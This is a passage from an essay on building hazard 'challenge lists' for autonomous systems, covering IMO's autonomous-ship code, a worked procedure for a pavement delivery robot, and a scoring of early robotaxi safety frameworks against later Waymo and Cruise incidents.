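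Prompts suit a system with no accident record because they only have to make an engineer think of a problem, and nobody needs to know how often it occurs. If a standard prompted the driverless ferry's designers to consider out-of-date video, they could measure the delay that afternoon. But prompts can include only what their writers thought of, and a hurried developer can dismiss one in a sentence. The SASWG's objectives are shorter and broader, so they are less likely to leave out a whole subject, but the developer has to work out the specific dangers. A team with a new system could sensibly use both the prompts and the objectives.

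The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has had to write rules for autonomous ships with little experience of them. In May 2026 it adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July. In the preamble, IMO's safety committee recognises that existing rules don't fully address such ships. The code is voluntary for now and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Few crewless or remotely operated ships exist, although IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports a growing number of successful trials.

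Much of the code is goal-based. Goerlandt explains in *Risk assessment validity in the MASS Code* that the code sets high-level goals and translates them into functions and expected performance, but doesn't prescribe the technology. That makes sense when nobody yet knows which designs work best. The code covers fire safety and search and rescue, two of the areas where Wróbel and colleagues' replays of old accidents had shown that lacking a crew would be a disadvantage. IMO may well have thought of these without the replays, but either way it didn't need to wait for a fire on a crewless ship to include them.

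Other parts of the code show how hard it is to write rules before anyone has much experience. One example is whether a shore centre must follow the rules for keeping watch on a ship's bridge. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one delegation argued that there was too little experience of such centres to decide whether one could count as directly associated with the bridge. The committee's working group nevertheless kept a provision that lets a national authority treat a centre that way.

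IMO plans to correct such guesses through an "experience-building phase", in which countries will submit data on how the code works and IMO will analyse it and amend the code. The committee agreed to this phase in May, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it, so the committee postponed the framework, a reporting template and the data store specifications to its next session, in December 2026. IMO intends to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called the last two dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force.

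On the official timetable, IMO might have only a year or so of reports when drafting begins, and they will come from few ships. Japan's current programme, for example, uses four. If four ships ran for a year without an accident, their operators could be 95% confident only that the accident rate was below 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 per ship per year, or one accident per ship every 16 months.

The phase will therefore depend on what countries report besides accidents. In *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, Shahbakhsh worries that the evidence will come mostly from narrow, promotional trials in controlled conditions. Shahbakhsh wants operators to report near misses, failed transfers of control and procedures that didn't work, and to record where the ship was, who was in charge and how long it spent in each mode of operation. The hours in each mode are especially useful because they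 measure exposure. If two ships each have five failed transfers, but one ran autonomously for 50 hours and the other for 5,000, the first ship's failure rate is 100 times higher.

### A procedure, worked for a delivery robot

A team making a list for one new system can borrow from all of these documents. It needs to do six things:

1. Record each item's provenance, meaning the accident, near miss, observation, analysis or test that put it on the list.
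2. Make a table of the items against the kinds of evidence.
3. Mark every item that rests on accidents alone.
4. Find the parts of the system's use that have no items, and search these by other means.
5. State which systems the list covers.
6. Decide which events will trigger a revision.

Suppose a company is about to introduce a new pavement delivery robot in a hilly town, where one supervisor will watch thirty robots by video. The company has run an older model elsewhere. Its engineers begin their challenge list with six items.

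| Item | Accidents | Near misses with the old model | Watching human couriers | Hazard analysis | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot rolls into the road in front of a cyclist | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software forgets how a person was moving when the person's label changes | Yes | | | | |
| Robot drives on with someone caught underneath | Yes | | | | |
| Robot stops on a narrow pavement, so a wheelchair user has to go round it in the road | | | Yes | | |
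| Supervisor overrides the robot after looking at old video | | | | Yes | |
| Brakes slip on a steep, wet pavement | | Yes | | Yes | Yes |

For each "Yes", the engineers write a short record. The one for the second item might read: "Tempe, March 2018, NTSB report. Applies to any robot that labels and tracks moving people. Checked in software version 4. Check again whenever the tracking changes." Someone who joins the company three years later can see why the item is on the list and when it is safe to remove it.

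Two items are based only on accidents, both involving cars. The mark means that the engineers have yet to find out whether the same thing can happen to their robot. It doesn't mean that the items are weak, since a person was hurt in each case. The engineers can check the tracking software by having someone push a bicycle past the robot until the bicycle's label changes. For the other item, they could lay a dummy's arm in front of the wheels to see whether the robot notices, which would reveal any fault without anyone getting hurt.

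The wheelchair and old-video items don't come from any accident or near miss, so a manager who wanted a shorter list might cut them first. The record makes it harder to cut them carelessly. A courier who meets a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement steps aside without thinking, so the problem didn't exist until the company removed the courier.

The engineers next look for gaps, for example by sorting the items by where the robot is. All six happen on a pavement or a road, and none in the depot, at the customer's door, or while an employee is fetching a broken robot. These gaps probably exist because the engineers focused on moving traffic, which is what people worry about with robots. So they spend a day with couriers and depot staff and run a HAZOP on loading and unloading. They might find that customers reach into the compartment as the lid closes, or that an employee has to kneel in the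 road to free a jammed wheel.

The scope could be "wheeled robots under 50 kg that travel at walking pace on pavements and have a remote supervisor". If the company later builds a flying model, its engineers will know they can't reuse the list unchanged. The items about labels and old video would still apply, but the item about the narrow pavement would not, and the list would contain nothing about parcels falling on people.

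The company should tie revisions to events as well as dates. Sensible triggers include any injury, a near miss that fits no item, new prediction software, the first winter with snow, and an increase in the number of robots per supervisor. The SASWG timed the first three editions of its objectives to its club's symposiums in 2019, 2020 and 2022. Fixed dates are convenient for a general document, but Waymo's software with the school-bus fault was in wide use for only about two months, so a company that reviewed its list every two years could have missed the whole episode.

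A small company may resent the effort this procedure takes as paperwork, but most of that effort goes into checks the company would need anyway. Engineers can record where an item came from in a minute when they add it to the list, but may be unable to trace it two years later.

### Testing old lists against later events

We can also judge a list by whether it included what later went wrong, but hindsight can bias that judgment. Anyone who knows that a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian after a crash will be inclined to read "post-crash behaviour" as a prediction of that event. We can avoid this by setting the scoring rule before reading the list.

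The checker describes each event as a trigger and a harmful response, then scores the list for that event. The score is "named" if one item includes both, "vague" if an item includes only one or gives a broad category that covers the event, and "absent" otherwise. An item that would fit almost any accident, such as "system safety" or "unknown unknowns", does not count.

The test uses four later events. In 2025, after a software update, Waymo taxis that had stopped for school buses drove past them. In 2023, after a collision, a Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. From 2023 onwards, driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews at work. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo taxis stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said its taxis could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote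 staff a request to confirm this, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

Three early lists are short enough to score here. The Safety Critical Systems Club summarises NHTSA's twelve safety elements and the five safety areas in Waymo's report, both from 2017. The SASWG's challenges, from early 2018, come from the paper by Alexander and colleagues and the selection on the roboticlab.eu page, so "absent" in the last column means absent from both sources.

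| Later event | NHTSA's headings (2017) | Waymo's areas (2017) | SASWG's challenges (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update makes taxis pass school buses | Vague: traffic laws | Absent | Vague: updates that lose important behaviours |
| Taxi drags a pedestrian after a crash | Vague: post-crash behaviour | Vague: protecting people in a crash | Absent |
| Taxis block emergency crews | Vague: traffic laws | Vague: harm to first responders without a crash | Absent |
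| Power cut strands taxis waiting for staff | Vague: fallback | Absent | Vague: systems needing impractical amounts of human oversight |

Of the twelve scores, none is "named", eight are "vague" and four are "absent". Waymo's area on harm without a crash probably comes closest to "named", since it mentions first responders. But an engineer reading it might think of a firefighter getting an electric shock from a damaged car, and never consider a taxi parked across the exit of a fire station.

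NHTSA's headings vaguely cover all four events, but this is very weak evidence of foresight because they would cover invented events just as easily. For example, "human machine interface" would cover a taxi that locked in a choking passenger, and "vehicle cybersecurity" would cover one that hackers drove into a river. Only a "named" score would be good evidence of foresight.

A vague item can encourage the wrong design. Under "post-crash behaviour", NHTSA's guidance suggested that a vehicle might move to a safe place off the road, depending on how severe the crash was. This is roughly what the Cruise taxi tried to do. The advice is sensible for most crashes, but an engineer who followed it without asking where the injured person was could have built a vehicle with the same fault.

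In 2017, these lists could probably have included three of the four events. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "no" to traffic lights would have imagined a power cut. An STPA team would have asked when pulling over is unsafe. Anyone who spent a day with a fire crew would have heard about drivers who get in the way. The school-bus failures were much harder to foresee, because they arose from a feature and a prediction method that came years later. This assessment benefits from hindsight, since the same methods would have produced hundreds of other items, and nobody in 2017 knew which four would make the news.

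The test is also small and somewhat unfair. It scores headings and short descriptions rather than the full documents, which are more detailed. The four events became well known partly because they were surprising, so any list would tend to do badly on them. All four involve American robotaxis, so the test is little guide to how a list would do for ships or hospitals. Whoever worded the triggers already knew what had happened.

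A working group could run a much fairer version of this test by planning it in advance. It would publish the scoring rule with its list. Some years later, someone who hadn't read the list would describe each new accident as a trigger and a response. Two other people would separately score the list against these descriptions, with a few invented accidents mixed in as a control. The group would also have to report the list's length, because a list of 5,000 items could cover nearly everything and still be useless to an engineer who has only a month to work through it.

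The SASWG's heading "interacting items" is too late for this test, since the objectives for whole machines first appeared in 2020. It would have scored only "vague" for the power cut. Still, the one heading that none of the six frameworks shared does cover a real problem, because a taxi has to work with traffic lights and remote staff that are outside the vehicle.

### Whether general lists are too vague to use

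Many engineers would take these scores as proof that general lists are useless. McDermid and colleagues make the milder complaint that generic frameworks, including the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidelines, generally fall short of objective criteria that could serve as a basis for compliance. For example, an inspector can't fail a company for neglecting "fallback" if nobody has said what a good fallback is.

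The SASWG deliberately used loose words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that its guidance could apply to many industries, and it expects developers to explain and justify what these words mean in their own case. An inspector can then check whether a company has set a threshold and given its reasons. But the inspector would need other grounds to judge whether the threshold is strict enough, so the complaint about loose wording is largely right if the list is meant for enforcing rules.

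McDermid and colleagues propose a more specific process, called SACE, with eight phases that lead to a safety case for one system in one setting. Their example is a humanoid robot that might work in either a factory or a retirement home. The machine could be the same, but the hazards and precautions would differ, so the developer has to define the setting before looking for hazardous scenarios. One phase deals with what happens when the system strays outside the conditions it was designed for, which would help an engineer much more than a heading such as "environment".

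But somebody still has to think of the scenarios. McDermid and colleagues say that a driverless car's safety concept would include giving way to emergency services, and add that recent events show this doesn't always happen. They were writing after a robotaxi failed to give way in San Francisco in August 2023. A general list can give engineers such scenarios before their own system has had an accident, and they can use a process like SACE to turn the scenarios into requirements and tests.

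A list maker can make general items more usable by attaching special cases to them. "Post-crash behaviour" is much more helpful if the list also cites the Cruise crash and notes which other machines the lesson applies to. Engineers can then add to the item as they solve more cases, which is how the SASWG expected general solutions to emerge.

It also helps to turn each heading into a question with a number in the answer. The delivery company can't act on "Fallback", but it can quickly work out the answer to "How long will a robot wait if all of them ask for help at once?" If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to help each of the thirty robots, the last one will wait 15 minutes, possibly in the middle of a road. The company can find this out before its first delivery and either add staff or let the robots finish crossing by themselves.
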